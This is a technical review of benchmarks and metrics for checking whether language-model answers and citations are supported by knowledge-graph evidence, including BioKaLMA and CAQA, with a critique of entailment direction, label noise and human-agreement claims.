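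One fault they describe is "patchwork aggregation", in which separate pieces of evidence each support part of a claim but together do not support all of it. The Airbus verdict closely resembles this because one triple mentions Toulouse, another mentions Blagnac, and none connects the two. ClaimVer's existing checks pass the verdict because all three triples are real. A further check that the triples together entail the full claim should reject it.

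## BioKaLMA: answers that cite triples and mark what the graph lacks

ClaimVer searches for evidence after a text is written. In *Towards Verifiable Generation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) instead had the language model cite its evidence while writing. They call the task KaLMA (Knowledge-aware Language Model Attribution) and their test set of biographical questions BioKaLMA. The model gets a question and a set of Wikidata triples, and after each sentence of its answer it cites the triples that the sentence relies on. If a sentence needs a fact that the graph lacks, the model writes [NA], short for "Not Applicable Citation". A sentence that the graph only partly covers can have both a citation and an [NA].

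[NA] means much the same as the verdict "unsupported", except that the model applies it to its own sentence. The task has no marker for contradicted claims.

The [NA] marker can warn readers about a false claim. In an answer about the American novelist Stephen Crane, who died in 1900, ChatGPT wrote that his stories about college life included "The Eighty-Yard Run", which he based on his time as a football player at Syracuse University, and it put [NA] after the sentence. The claim is false. Irwin Shaw wrote that story decades after Crane's death, and the triples list Crane's sport as baseball. The marker can also appear after a true claim that Wikidata lacks.

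### Building the questions

BioKaLMA has 1,085 entries. Each starts from a sentence in an existing biographical database about two related people, along with a triple for their relation, such as (William Shakespeare, spouse, Anne Hathaway). There is also an actress called Anne Hathaway, so Li and colleagues look up all Wikidata entries with the two names and keep the pair connected by the right relation. The triples one step away from these two people form a pool.

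OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, then labels the sentence with triples from the pool. In each later round, a program picks another triple and the model extends the paragraph to include it. The program favours triples that read naturally after the existing text and those with rare relations, because a common relation such as gender is not very informative. After five rounds, the model writes two questions that the paragraph would answer, one general and one specific. The triples used become the questions' minimum knowledge set, which averages 6.8 triples and replaces a human-written model answer.

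The "minimum" set can include triples that an answer doesn't need. One entry is about the footballer Diego Simeone and his son Giovanni, and in the fourth round the program added the triple that Diego had COVID-19. The specific question asks who the two men are and how their careers differ. A good answer would leave out the illness, which would lower its recall.

Other sets have too few triples to answer their question. One question is about the contributions of the brothers Oscar and Richard Hertwig to anatomy and biology. Its five triples cover an occupation, a teacher, a student and a Nobel Prize nomination, but no contribution.

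Li and colleagues had two annotators check 50 entries. They judged 84% of the triples necessary for the specific questions and 73% for the general ones, and agreed with each other 86% of the time. The specific questions scored lower for naturalness (3.52 out of 5, against 4.38 for the general ones), but the main experiments use them because they fit their triples better. The annotators were not asked to look for useful triples missing from the sets, which matters for the precision score below.

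### Four scores for one answer

Li and colleagues score citations in four ways:

- **Correctness** is the share of citations that exactly match a triple in the retrieved subgraph, including the Wikidata identifier of the person.
- **Precision** is the share of citations that are correct and also belong to the minimum knowledge set.
- **Recall** is the share of the minimum knowledge set that the answer correctly cites.
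- **Alignment** is the share of sentence-citation pairs in which the sentence entails the cited triple, according to an entailment model called TRUE.

Suppose the question is who Stephen Crane was and what he is known for. The minimum knowledge set has four triples: he was a writer, his notable work is *The Red Badge of Courage*, he belonged to the movement of literary realism, and he attended Syracuse University. A model gives the following invented answer, with five citations.

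| Sentence | Cited triple (subject: Crane) | Correct? | In minimum set? | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Crane was a writer born in Newark. | occupation: writer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (same sentence) | place of birth: Newark | Yes | No | Yes |
| He wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* after fighting in the American Civil War. | notable works: *The Red Badge of Courage* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He died in Badenweiler. | movement: literary realism | Yes | Yes | No |
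| He studied at Harvard. | alma mater: Harvard University | No | No | Yes |

Correctness and alignment are both 4/5, or 80%. Precision is 3/5, or 60%. Recall is 3/4, or 75%, because the answer never cites the Syracuse triple. Yet the citations fully support only one of the four sentences.

The sentence about Badenweiler gets full credit for correctness, precision and recall because it cites a real triple that the question needs. But that triple gives Crane's literary movement, which is no evidence of where he died, and only alignment detects the mismatch.

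The Harvard sentence has the opposite problem. The model invented a triple that matches the sentence, so the two align perfectly and the error shows up only in the correctness score.

The Civil War sentence passes every test. The war ended six years before Crane was born.

The instructions Li and colleagues used to build the dataset also pair a sentence with a real triple that contradicts it. Their worked example labels the statement that the painter Artemisia Gentileschi was born on 8 July 1593 with a triple that gives the year as 1596.

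### The direction of entailment

The Civil War sentence passes because the alignment test swaps the premise and the hypothesis. An entailment model judges whether a first text, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis. To test whether evidence supports a claim, the evidence should be the premise and the claim the hypothesis. *Cite Pretrain* (2025), which trains models to cite documents from memory, uses this order for long answers. So does the AIS test, which is worded "According to *P*, *s*".

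Li and colleagues write that they check whether the sentence entails the citation, and an example in their appendix confirms it. The premise is a sentence saying that Hertwig spent his final 40 working years as a professor at the University of Jena, and the hypothesis is "employer: University of Jena". The sentence entails the triple, but the triple doesn't establish that he was a professor or that he stayed for 40 years. A sentence saying that he was a gardener at the university for six months would also pass.

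This is true of the test in general, because a sentence that entails a triple still entails it after someone adds another statement, true or false. Unsupported additions therefore can't lower the alignment score, as long as the entailment model works correctly. The usual test checks whether the evidence entails the sentence, so the evidence must also support every addition.

ChatGPT's answer about Crane says that he wrote about his atheistic views on religion, and cites the triple (religion: atheism). The triple establishes that he was an atheist, but not that he wrote about his atheism.

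The hypothesis also leaves out the subject of the triple. "Employer: University of Jena" could be about anyone, and Li and colleagues deliberately built their questions around more than one person. In the Hertwig entry, the minimum knowledge set includes a triple listing Stanislaus von Prowazek as a doctoral student of Richard Hertwig. Suppose an answer names Oscar as Prowazek's supervisor and cites Richard's triple. The citation is correct, it belongs to the minimum set, and the sentence entails "doctoral student: Stanislaus von Prowazek", so the answer gets full credit even though it names the wrong brother.

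The test is reversed because one sentence can cite several triples. For example, GPT-4 gave Crane's dates and places of birth and death in a single sentence and cited four triples. No single triple entails the whole sentence, so testing each one in the usual direction would reject four good citations.

A better solution is to put the names back, combine all of a sentence's triples into one premise, and test whether it entails the sentence. For GPT-4's sentence, this would show that the four triples cover everything except "American writer". The graph has triples for Crane's nationality and occupation, but GPT-4 didn't cite them there.

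*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) takes a similar approach with documents. A language model compares each statement with all the passages cited for it and can label the statement "partially supported" when the passages cover more than half of it but omit or contradict a small part. That label would suit many sentences with invented details. But the prompt is not strict, since it defines full support as support for "most information" in the statement.

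### What the models scored

These are some of the 2023 results, in percent, for the specific questions:

| Model | Correctness | Precision | Recall | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6 | 36.0 | 43.6 | 92.0 |
| ChatGPT (temperature 0.5) | 94.8 | 29.9 | 49.0 | 84.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.2 | 7.7 | 41.1 | 47.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 59.0 | 14.9 | 16.8 | 66.9 |

GPT-4 rarely invented a triple. Its precision was only 36.0%, mainly because a citation counted as correct only if the program had picked that triple when it built the question. A recall of 43.6% on sets of 6.8 triples works out to about three hits per answer, which at that precision implies about eight citations. Most of the other five were real triples that matched something in their sentence, like Crane's birthplace in the example above.

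Retrieval errors explain only part of the low recall. The baseline system found the right subgraph about 76% of the time, and ChatGPT's recall with this retrieval was 49.0%. When Li and colleagues supplied the right subgraphs, recall rose to 57.1%.

The models are old, and newer work on citing triples uses other tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable. The newer work also finds that a citation can be poor even when the cited triple is in the graph. *Cite What You Explore* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BAR, a system that predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will develop one of eight diseases and cites triples from a medical knowledge graph. BAR rejects any triple that isn't in the graph, so every citation is correct in Li and colleagues' sense.

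Even so, GPT-4o judged only 77% of BAR's citations relevant on one set of hospital records and 74% on another. Two competing methods scored between 50% and 59%. A citation counted as relevant if it described a mechanism, risk factor or pathway connecting the patient's conditions to the disease. BAR used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might choose more relevant citations.

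Accurate predictions did not guarantee relevant citations either. When Chen and colleagues removed the citation part of the training reward, the predictions stayed nearly as accurate, but the share of relevant citations fell substantially.

Relevance is a weaker standard than support. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) asks human and model judges separately whether a citation supports the claim and whether it is relevant to it. The paper also shows that citing exact evidence is much harder than citing a general source. In one comparison, a Qwen model had an F1 of 58 for naming the right document but only 6 for the right passage. A different citation method raised the passage score to 24 but lowered the document score to 49.

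Another weakness of scores that only check existence is that they depend on the graph. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) examines a score for legal answers that measures the share of cited statutes found in a graph built from court practice. A real statute that the graph lacks counts as invented, and an answer that cites nothing gets a perfect score.

### Recognising missing facts

To test the [NA] marker, Li and colleagues needed to know which facts were missing. They started with the right subgraphs and removed one, two or three triples of the minimum knowledge set. The citation scores changed as follows, in percent:

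| Triples removed | Correctness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5 | 30.1 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 94.1 | 26.1 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 94.0 | 21.0 | 31.4 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

Correctness hardly changed, so the model did not start inventing triples to fill the gaps. Recall fell partly because a model can't correctly cite a triple that isn't there. But if the model had cited the remaining triples as often as before, recall after three removals would have been about 32%, and it was 20.4%. The rest of the fall may have happened because the removed triples were the ones the model would most readily have cited, or because losing one fact led it to leave out related ones.

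It probably matters which triples are missing. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed triples from the evidence for a different set of questions. Performance fell most when they removed triples next to the answer. Removing triples that were around the entities named in the question but not connected to the answer often made no difference and sometimes helped.

The [NA] marker is measured by recall and precision. Recall is the share of removed triples that are entailed by at least one sentence marked [NA], and it was about 15% regardless of how many triples were removed. Precision is the share of sentences marked [NA] that entail a removed triple, and it rose as more triples were removed.

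The misses behind the 15% score include both unsupported claims that the model stated without a warning and removed facts that the answer never mentioned. Only the unsupported claims should worry readers. If someone removes Crane's birthplace and the answer doesn't say where he was born, the score counts a miss, although leaving out an unknown fact is sensible. So the score doesn't mean that the model failed to flag 85% of its unsupported statements.

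Precision could also have risen even if the model placed its markers no better, because a marked sentence has three chances of matching a removed triple when three are removed. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than Li and colleagues suggest that the marker locates missing facts more accurately when the graph has more gaps. The definition of precision can also penalise good warnings. The [NA] on "The Eighty-Yard Run" would probably count as a mistake, because the graph never had a triple about that story to remove.

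The prompt may have contributed to the low recall. It shows how to use the marker with a single worked example, from which Li and colleagues deliberately left out some triples. The example correctly puts [NA] after Artemisia Gentileschi's date of birth. But it also gives Pisa as her father Orazio's birthplace without an [NA], although that fact isn't in the supplied triples.

A newer experiment gives a clearer picture because the model had to respond to every question. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) gave Llama-4-Scout, a Meta model from 2025, questions with subgraphs retrieved from Freebase or Wikidata. The model had to name one or more entities from the subgraph or answer "unknown".

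| Test set | "Unknown" when the answer was missing | "Unknown" when the answer was present |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 39.1% | 3.6% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 55.4% | 11.2% |
| PUGG (Polish) | 39.6% | 1.0% |

The model clearly responded to missing facts, but when the subgraph lacked a correct answer, it still named a wrong entity in 45% to 61% of cases. The subgraph contained a correct answer for only 40% to 63% of the questions.

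Sawczyn and colleagues also trained a small graph network to spot wrong answers, which it did with F1 scores of 82 to 87. Sending the flagged answers back to the model for another try raised the F1 of its answers by 13 to 14.5 points. A second language model worked less well as a checker on WebQSP, where GPT-5-mini caught only 45% of the wrong answers when given the subgraph and the first model's reasoning.

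Both "unknown" and [NA] leave a claim undecided when the graph lacks the relevant fact. That is right under the open-world assumption, but not where the graph is known to hold a complete list. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), earlier work on missing support tested whether models abstain, hedge or ask for clarification, but did not examine when a missing fact justifies the answer "no".

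### Similar rates are not agreement

Li and colleagues compared their alignment score with human judgement. They took 100 sentence-citation pairs from each of three systems, and two of four annotators labelled each set. The last column below, calculated from the two rates, shows how often the entailment model and people could disagree if both had labelled the same pairs.

| System | Aligned, automatic | Aligned, human average | Agreement between annotators | Possible disagreement, model and people |
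|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 84.5% | 82.0% | 90% | 2.5% to 33.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | 47.8% | 45.5% | 97% | 2.3% to 93.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 66.9% | 64.5% | 89% | 2.4% to 68.6% |

The automatic and human rates differ by at most 2.5 points, and Li and colleagues conclude that the automatic score is reliable. But similar rates don't establish that the entailment model and people accept the same pairs. For ChatGPT, the model rejects 15.5% of pairs and people reject 18%. If these were entirely different pairs, the two would disagree on 33.5% of the sample. A program that ignored the text and accepted a random 84.5% of pairs would come just as close to the human rate, and would agree with people on about 72% of pairs.

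The two rates seem to come from different sets of pairs. The automatic figures match those in the main results, which cover all the answers, while the human figures come from samples of 100. In a sample of that size, chance alone can move a rate of 82% by seven points in either direction.

The comparison gives some evidence that the score can rank systems, because people and the entailment model put the three systems in the same order, with gaps of about 20 points between them. It gives no evidence about whether the verdict on any particular citation is right.

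The annotators agreed fairly well. The appendix reports only raw agreement, but if both annotators accepted pairs at the average rate, kappa would be about 0.66 for ChatGPT, 0.94 for LLaMA-7B and 0.76 for Vicuna-13B.

However, the annotators' instructions repeat the problem with the direction of entailment. Annotators check whether the sentence contains the given knowledge, as if this were the same as checking whether the knowledge supports the sentence. In one example, a sentence gives Crane's nationality, occupation, and dates and places of birth and death. The label given as correct is "supported", although the only knowledge provided is his date of birth. An annotator following these instructions would also accept the Civil War sentence, so even perfect agreement between people and the entailment model would not have revealed the fault.

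Chen and colleagues tested their judge more informatively, by having two annotators and GPT-4o label the same 300 citations for relevance. On the 254 where the annotators agreed, GPT-4o matched their label with a kappa of 0.83, but this excludes the 46 citations they disagreed on. On all 300, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.76 with one annotator and 0.65 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.69.

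## CAQA: using a knowledge graph to build a test for checkers

To test a checker, researchers need claims whose correct verdicts they already know, and labelling claims by hand is slow. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024, a different team from the one behind RefChecker) get the verdicts from a knowledge graph instead. They take the triples that answer a question, edit them in a known way, and have a language model rewrite the result as prose. A checker then receives the question, an answer and the prose, and judges how well the prose supports the answer. The edit determines the correct label, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

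The resulting dataset, Complex Attributed Question Answering (CAQA), has 161,174 examples, of which 23,963 are for testing and the rest for training. The checker has no access to the graph and does not search for evidence, so CAQA tests only the verdict step, not entity linking or retrieval.

### One subgraph, four labels

The questions come from two existing collections, GrailQA and WebQuestionsSP. Each question has a query that finds its answer in Freebase, and running the query returns a subgraph, the triples that lead from the entities in the question to the answer. Suppose the question asks for an official language of the country that Mohammad Najibullah led, and the answer is Pashto. This adapts one of the paper's examples, with invented edits:

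| Edit | Triples after the edit | CAQA label |
|---|---|---|
| None | (Mohammad Najibullah, president of, Afghanistan), (Afghanistan, official language, Pashto) | Supportive |
| Delete a triple | (Afghanistan, official language, Pashto) | Partially supportive |
| Replace the answer | (Mohammad Najibullah, president of, Afghanistan), (Afghanistan, official language, Portuguese) | Contradictory |
| Swap the subgraph | (Mohammad Najibullah, educated at, Kabul University), (Kabul University, type, public university) | Irrelevant |

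The program deletes a random triple from a chain like this one, or a whole branch where several branches meet at the answer. A replacement answer must have the same type as the original and must not be an answer according to Freebase. The irrelevant subgraph has a similar shape and keeps the subject of the question but is otherwise unrelated.

The labels supportive, contradictory and irrelevant correspond to supported, contradicted and unsupported claims. Partially supportive evidence also leaves a claim unsupported, because it establishes only part of the claim. Hu and colleagues give it a separate label because it is a common fault. They examined 234 answers from a system that cites its sources and found that 24.8% cited evidence for only part of the answer, 10.7% cited contradictory evidence and 12.0% cited irrelevant evidence. Partial support is still common in newer systems. *Verifiable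 by Construction* (2026) studies models that back clinical claims with verbatim quotes, and finds that most models' quotes support the vast majority of claims at least partly, but often not fully.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, then turns the triples into a citation and the bare answer into a full sentence.

### Four levels of complexity

CAQA also sorts its examples by how the facts combine to give the answer:

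| Level | Small graph | Question it answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | (*Remorse*, episode of, *All Things Considered*) | Which episode belongs to this radio programme? | 84,238 |
| Union | (Rick Scott, educated at, University of Missouri–Kansas City), (Rick Scott, educated at, Southern Methodist University) | Which universities did Rick Scott attend? | 6,233 |
| Intersection | (Macintosh 128K, designer, Steve Jobs), (NeXT Computer, designer, Steve Jobs) | Who designed both computers? | 15,465 |
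| Concatenation | (Mohammad Najibullah, president of, Afghanistan), (Afghanistan, official language, Pashto) | What is an official language of Najibullah's country? | 55,238 |

To get enough hard examples, Hu and colleagues extend simple queries. They may add a triple at either end of a query, which lengthens the chain or adds a second condition on the answer. For a query with one triple, they may also look up other entities with the same name and combine the answers. GPT-3.5-turbo then writes a new question to match the extended query.

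The levels are hard to compare because the labels may not be spread evenly across them. The program deletes nothing from a single-triple query, because deleting its only triple would leave no evidence. If no single-level example therefore has the label "partially supportive", all 5,065 examples with that label in the test set belong to the other three levels, where they make up 37% of the examples. A checker could then score lower on those levels because that label is harder, even if it had no trouble combining facts.

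### When replacing an answer creates a contradiction

Replacing the answer in a citation makes the citation contradict the original answer only if the relation allows just one answer. This works for birthplaces but not for official languages. Afghanistan has at least two, Pashto and Dari, and the paper's own version of the question lists both. A citation naming Portuguese as an official language is false, but it doesn't rule out Pashto. The correct verdict is therefore "unsupported", but CAQA's label is "contradictory". Similarly, evidence that Rick Scott attended a third university would not refute that he attended the first two.

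The editing rule makes no exception for such relations, and Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the 43,043 contradictory examples involve them. *LLMpedia*'s prompt illustrates "refuted" with a safer example, a claim that something was founded in 1850 and evidence that it was founded in 1920. The two dates conflict because founding year is normally a single-valued relation.

Some of the labels are correct only because of how the answer is worded. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo expanded a short answer into a sentence about "the group that fought in the Battle of Vicksburg" and was based in Montgomery. "The group" implies that there was only one, so evidence naming another group would conflict with the sentence. This implication comes from the rewriting, not from the graph, and the correct label would be different if the sentence said "a group".

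Gaps in Freebase can also lead to wrong labels. If Freebase listed Pashto but not Dari, the program could pick Dari as the wrong answer. The citation would then be true and compatible with the original answer, but it would still be labeled "contradictory".

Even the paper's example of the label is doubtful. The answer says that George Pal directed a production called *Puppetoons*, and the citation says that Arnold Leibovit directed *The Puppetoon Movie* in 1987. Both statements can be true, because *Puppetoons* was Pal's series of short films and Leibovit's film is a later compilation.

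Deleting a triple has its own difficulty, because the result depends on which triple is deleted. If the program deletes the triple about Pashto, the only evidence left is that Najibullah was president of Afghanistan. CAQA labels this partially supportive, but a reader could reasonably call it irrelevant to a question about languages. Hu and colleagues' human annotators often confused these two labels.

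Deletion also reproduces only one kind of partial support. *Verifiable by Construction* divides partial support into unsupported additions and problems with causation, scope and strength. Deleting a triple produces something like an unsupported addition. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) tests for overstatement by strengthening a claim while keeping the evidence fixed, for instance by changing "may" to "will" or a range to a single figure. Plain triples do not record such differences, so editing them will not produce overstatements of this kind.

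### What is lost when triples become prose

Hu and colleagues had two annotators compare 100 generated texts with their triples. One found that 92 texts stated all the triples correctly and the other found 95, with a kappa of 0.76. Errors in the remaining 5% to 8% could make the labels wrong. For example, if GPT-3.5-turbo leaves out a triple from a supportive subgraph, the citation becomes only partially supportive but keeps its supportive label.

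The annotators checked equal numbers of citations and questions, but no answer sentences. They could report a missing triple or a statement that contradicted the triples, but had no category for a true statement that the triples did not contain. Such an addition can undo the edit. If GPT-3.5-turbo wrote that Pashto is an official language of Afghanistan, "which Najibullah once led", it would restore the deleted fact from memory, but the example would still be labelled "partially supportive".

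Prose also drops the identifiers that tell entities apart. The paper's example of the union extension has two people named Rick Scott, who have different birthplaces and separate identifiers in the graph. In prose, the evidence becomes one statement that Rick Scott was born in Bloomington and another that Rick Scott was born in Stone Mountain, and the "supportive" answer names both places. A careful checker would object that one person can't have two birthplaces, and CAQA would count the objection as an error. Union examples make up only 4% of the dataset, so the effect on overall scores is probably small.

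The Steve Jobs example shows how much the prose can differ from the intended facts. One citation names Jerry Manock as the designer of the Macintosh 128K and says he worked with Jobs. The other lists Apple employees who followed Jobs to NeXT. The paper presents these as support for the answer that Jobs designed both computers, but neither says he designed either one.

### Scores on CAQA

Hu and colleagues tested 25 evaluators, their term for checkers. Two were existing attribution checkers. AutoIS is an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that outputs only yes or no. AttrScore is a version of the language model Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned to output "supported", "contradicted" or "unsupported". The other 23 were general language models, tested without examples, with one example per label, or after fine-tuning on CAQA's training set.

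The table shows some of the results. The overall score is micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every example gets exactly one label. The other columns give the F1 score for each label.

| Checker | Overall | Supportive | Partially supportive | Contradictory | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, no examples | 0.318 | 0.544 | 0.049 | 0.130 | 0.017 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B, no examples | 0.617 | 0.680 | 0.132 | 0.708 | 0.660 |
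| GPT-4, no examples | 0.630 | 0.771 | 0.456 | 0.745 | 0.473 |
| GPT-4, one example per label | 0.680 | 0.794 | 0.520 | 0.728 | 0.653 |
| AttrScore | 0.521 | 0.687 | – | 0.523 | 0.541 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.941 | 0.946 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.934 |

Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.1 8B scored barely better than the 0.28 that a program would get by always answering "supportive". Among models that judged the whole answer at once without fine-tuning, GPT-4 did best on partial support, but scored only 0.456 without examples and 0.520 with them. AttrScore has no label for partial support, so it inevitably gets 21% of the test set wrong.

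The GPT models' scores are not exactly comparable with the other models' scores. To save money, Hu and colleagues ran the GPT models on only 3,000 test examples. They also gave the GPT models a definition of each label, while the other models got only the label names because longer prompts often lowered their scores.

GPT-4's scores without examples were 0.685 on single facts, 0.616 on unions, 0.514 on intersections and 0.451 on chains. Hu and colleagues conclude that evaluators usually do worse on complex examples. But LLaMA-3.1 70B scored 0.545 on single facts and 0.549 on chains, and several other open models show a similarly flat pattern. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Weighted by the published make-up of the test set, the fine-tuned Mistral-v0.3's scores on the four levels average 0.915, but the paper reports 0.942 overall, so small differences between levels mean little.

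Splitting the answer into small facts helped only when the model also saw examples. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each fact separately and combined the verdicts by a fixed rule. With one example per label, its overall score rose from 0.664 to 0.716 and its score on partial support from 0.507 to 0.615. Without examples, the overall score barely changed, from 0.630 to 0.624.

### Errors caused by shared keywords

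Hu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to shared keywords. In one example, the question asks for a video game's soundtrack, but the evidence only names a designer who worked on the game. Evaluators often call this evidence supportive because, they say, the title and the words "video game" appear in both texts, and the evaluator fails to detect that the relation is different.

The way CAQA is built makes such errors likely, because an irrelevant subgraph keeps the subject of the question. Partially supportive evidence usually shares even more words with the answer, and Hu and colleagues report that evaluators more often mistake it for full support. When human annotators lacked knowledge of a subject, they also relied on matching keywords to tell partial support from irrelevance, which can lead to similar errors.

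A newer experiment, *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), isolates the problem better. Verma took citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and either replaced the cited case or changed only the page number within the same case. Fourteen model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether the cited text supported the legal claim. They caught 93% to 100% of citations to a random different case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. According to Verma, the models accepted wrong pages because those pages covered the same topic.

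More reasoning helped, but GPT-5.4 still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Stricter checkers also rejected more valid citations. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in those opinions, 61%, but wrongly flagged 35% of valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4% of valid citations but caught 37% of wrong pages. These labels are synthetic too, and a neighbouring page may also support the claim. Legal analysts agreed with the automatic labels in 84% to 88% of the cases they checked.

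### Comparing CAQA with human labels

Hu and colleagues labelled 300 test examples by hand and scored each evaluator against both the automatic labels and the human ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97. This shows that evaluators score similarly under either set of labels. It doesn't measure how often the labels themselves agree, though Hu and colleagues take it as confirmation that the automatic labels closely match human judgement.

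A high correlation is possible even if many labels are wrong. Suppose one in five automatic labels is wrong, with the errors spread at random over the other three labels. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time would score about 73% against these labels, and one that is right 30% of the time would score about 29%. The scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against the true accuracies, so the correlation would be perfect apart from sampling noise. A direct check would be to count how many of the 300 examples have the same label from both sources, but the paper doesn't report that number.

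The 300 examples may also be easier than average, because Hu and colleagues kept only those on which all three annotators agreed. Their appendix mentions 398 usable examples and a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.78. If the four labels were about equally common, the annotators were unanimous on about 300 of the 398, and the quarter on which they disagreed seems to have been left out.

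In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o judged whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to sentences from 45 systems. Their judgments ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79. But on 6,742 items that people had labelled from scratch, GPT-4o gave the same label only 56% of the time, which works out to a kappa of about 0.33. Its F1 on partial support works out to about 0.39, not far from its 0.445 on CAQA.

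The human judges also made mistakes. When another person reviewed a sample of the disagreements from that set, they sided with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original human judge in 31%. Some judges had missed facts in the middle or at the end of a passage.

The second human check on CAQA looked at smaller pieces. Hu and colleagues took 200 partially supportive examples, turned each triple of the original subgraph into a short statement, and asked how many of these sub-facts the citation supported. People accepted 58%. CAQA's own count, based on which triples survived the deletion, was 62%. The evaluators were much further off:

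| Evaluator | Share of sub-facts accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 84% |
| AutoIS | 44% |
| AttrScore | 25% |
| Three models fine-tuned on CAQA | 18% to 19% |

These differences are large enough to show disagreement on individual sub-facts. People rejected 42% of the sub-facts and GPT-4 rejected only 16%, so GPT-4 must have accepted at least 62% of those that people rejected. The fine-tuned models must have rejected at least about two-thirds of those that people accepted. AutoIS came closest to the human rate, but it may have rejected different sub-facts.

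The fine-tuned models' results are surprising given their scores above 0.9 on whole answers. The change of format may partly explain the results, since the models had learned to assign one of four labels to an answer to a question, and only "supportive" counted as accepting a sub-fact. Even so, a model that had learned to compare each fact with the evidence should have done better.

### Fine-tuned checkers on new data

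Hu and colleagues also built a small test, ALCE-FineGrained, from real citations. It has 215 hand-labelled examples from ALCE, an existing benchmark in which models answer questions and cite retrieved passages. Of these examples, 104 are supportive, 58 partially supportive, 25 contradictory and 28 irrelevant. The table also includes two trivial baselines calculated from those counts.

| Checker | Number of labels | Overall score |
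|---|---|---|
| Always "supportive" | 4 | 0.48 |
| AttrScore (Vicuna-13B) | 3 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned on CAQA | 4 | 0.38 |
| The same, with 800 more examples from ALCE | 4 | 0.52 |
| Always "not supportive" | 2 | 0.52 |
| AutoIS (T5-11B) | 2 | 0.54 |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned on CAQA | 2 | 0.63 |

After fine-tuning, Vicuna-13B scored 0.933 on CAQA but 0.38 on this test, worse than always answering "supportive". It beat AttrScore by about four examples, and AttrScore could not get any of the 58 partially supportive examples right. Training on another 800 ALCE examples, which GPT-4 labelled and sometimes edited, raised Vicuna-13B's score to just above the always-"supportive" baseline.

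The two-label comparison is more favourable to CAQA. AutoIS and the fine-tuned T5-11B have the same underlying model, and training on CAQA gave about 19 more correct answers out of 215. So some of what a model learns from CAQA carries over to other data, but the scores above 0.9 mostly reflect how well it has learned CAQA's own patterns. Most of CAQA's citations are short, at around 25 tokens (words or parts of words), and their faults come from a few fixed edits. ALCE's passages are longer and were not written to fit the question.

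Some of the hand labels are also debatable. One answer says that the Maryland Transportation Authority funds certain transport projects. The cited passage describes this funding but calls the organisation only "the Authority" and "MDTA". The label is "partially supportive" because the full name is missing, so AutoIS's verdict of "supportive" counts as an error. Many readers would agree with AutoIS. Such cases can affect which checker looks best. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a study of 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous labels substantially changed the rankings of fact-checking models.

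Small trained checkers can do well on other tests. *SEVA* (2026) lists F1 scores on ClearFacts, a test for fact-checking models. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 57,000 yes-or-no labels, scores 81.2, and the 8-billion-parameter ClearCheck scores about 84. Llama-3.1 8B without special training scores 67.2.

### Newer models and what they remember

No CAQA results are available for the newest models to compare with GPT-4's 0.630. Results on other tests suggest that the task remains hard, though those tests use different labels and evidence. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight models as judges of citations, on a test in which only 18.4% of citations support their claims. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 for support, 0.750, and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest, 0.649, but the margins of error overlap. GPT-5-mini scored 0.908 on judging whether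 a source was relevant and 0.710 on whether it supported the claim, the same gap between topic and support that Verma found. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), where the evidence is not limited to text, Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 73.1 on 917 human-labelled examples.

Shared keywords may lead a model to mistake partial support for full support, but the model may also be supplying the missing facts from memory, as Claude 2 often seemed to do in the RefChecker tests. CAQA's questions are about public facts in Freebase, many of which language models have probably memorised.

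*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ignore their own knowledge when grading answers against a reference. Each model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and judged whether the candidate matched the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, so a candidate giving the same wrong answer should count as a match. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Telling it more firmly to follow the reference reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

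The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the model's memory, which is strong evidence that the errors came from memory rather than from misunderstanding the task. Newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and a reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%.

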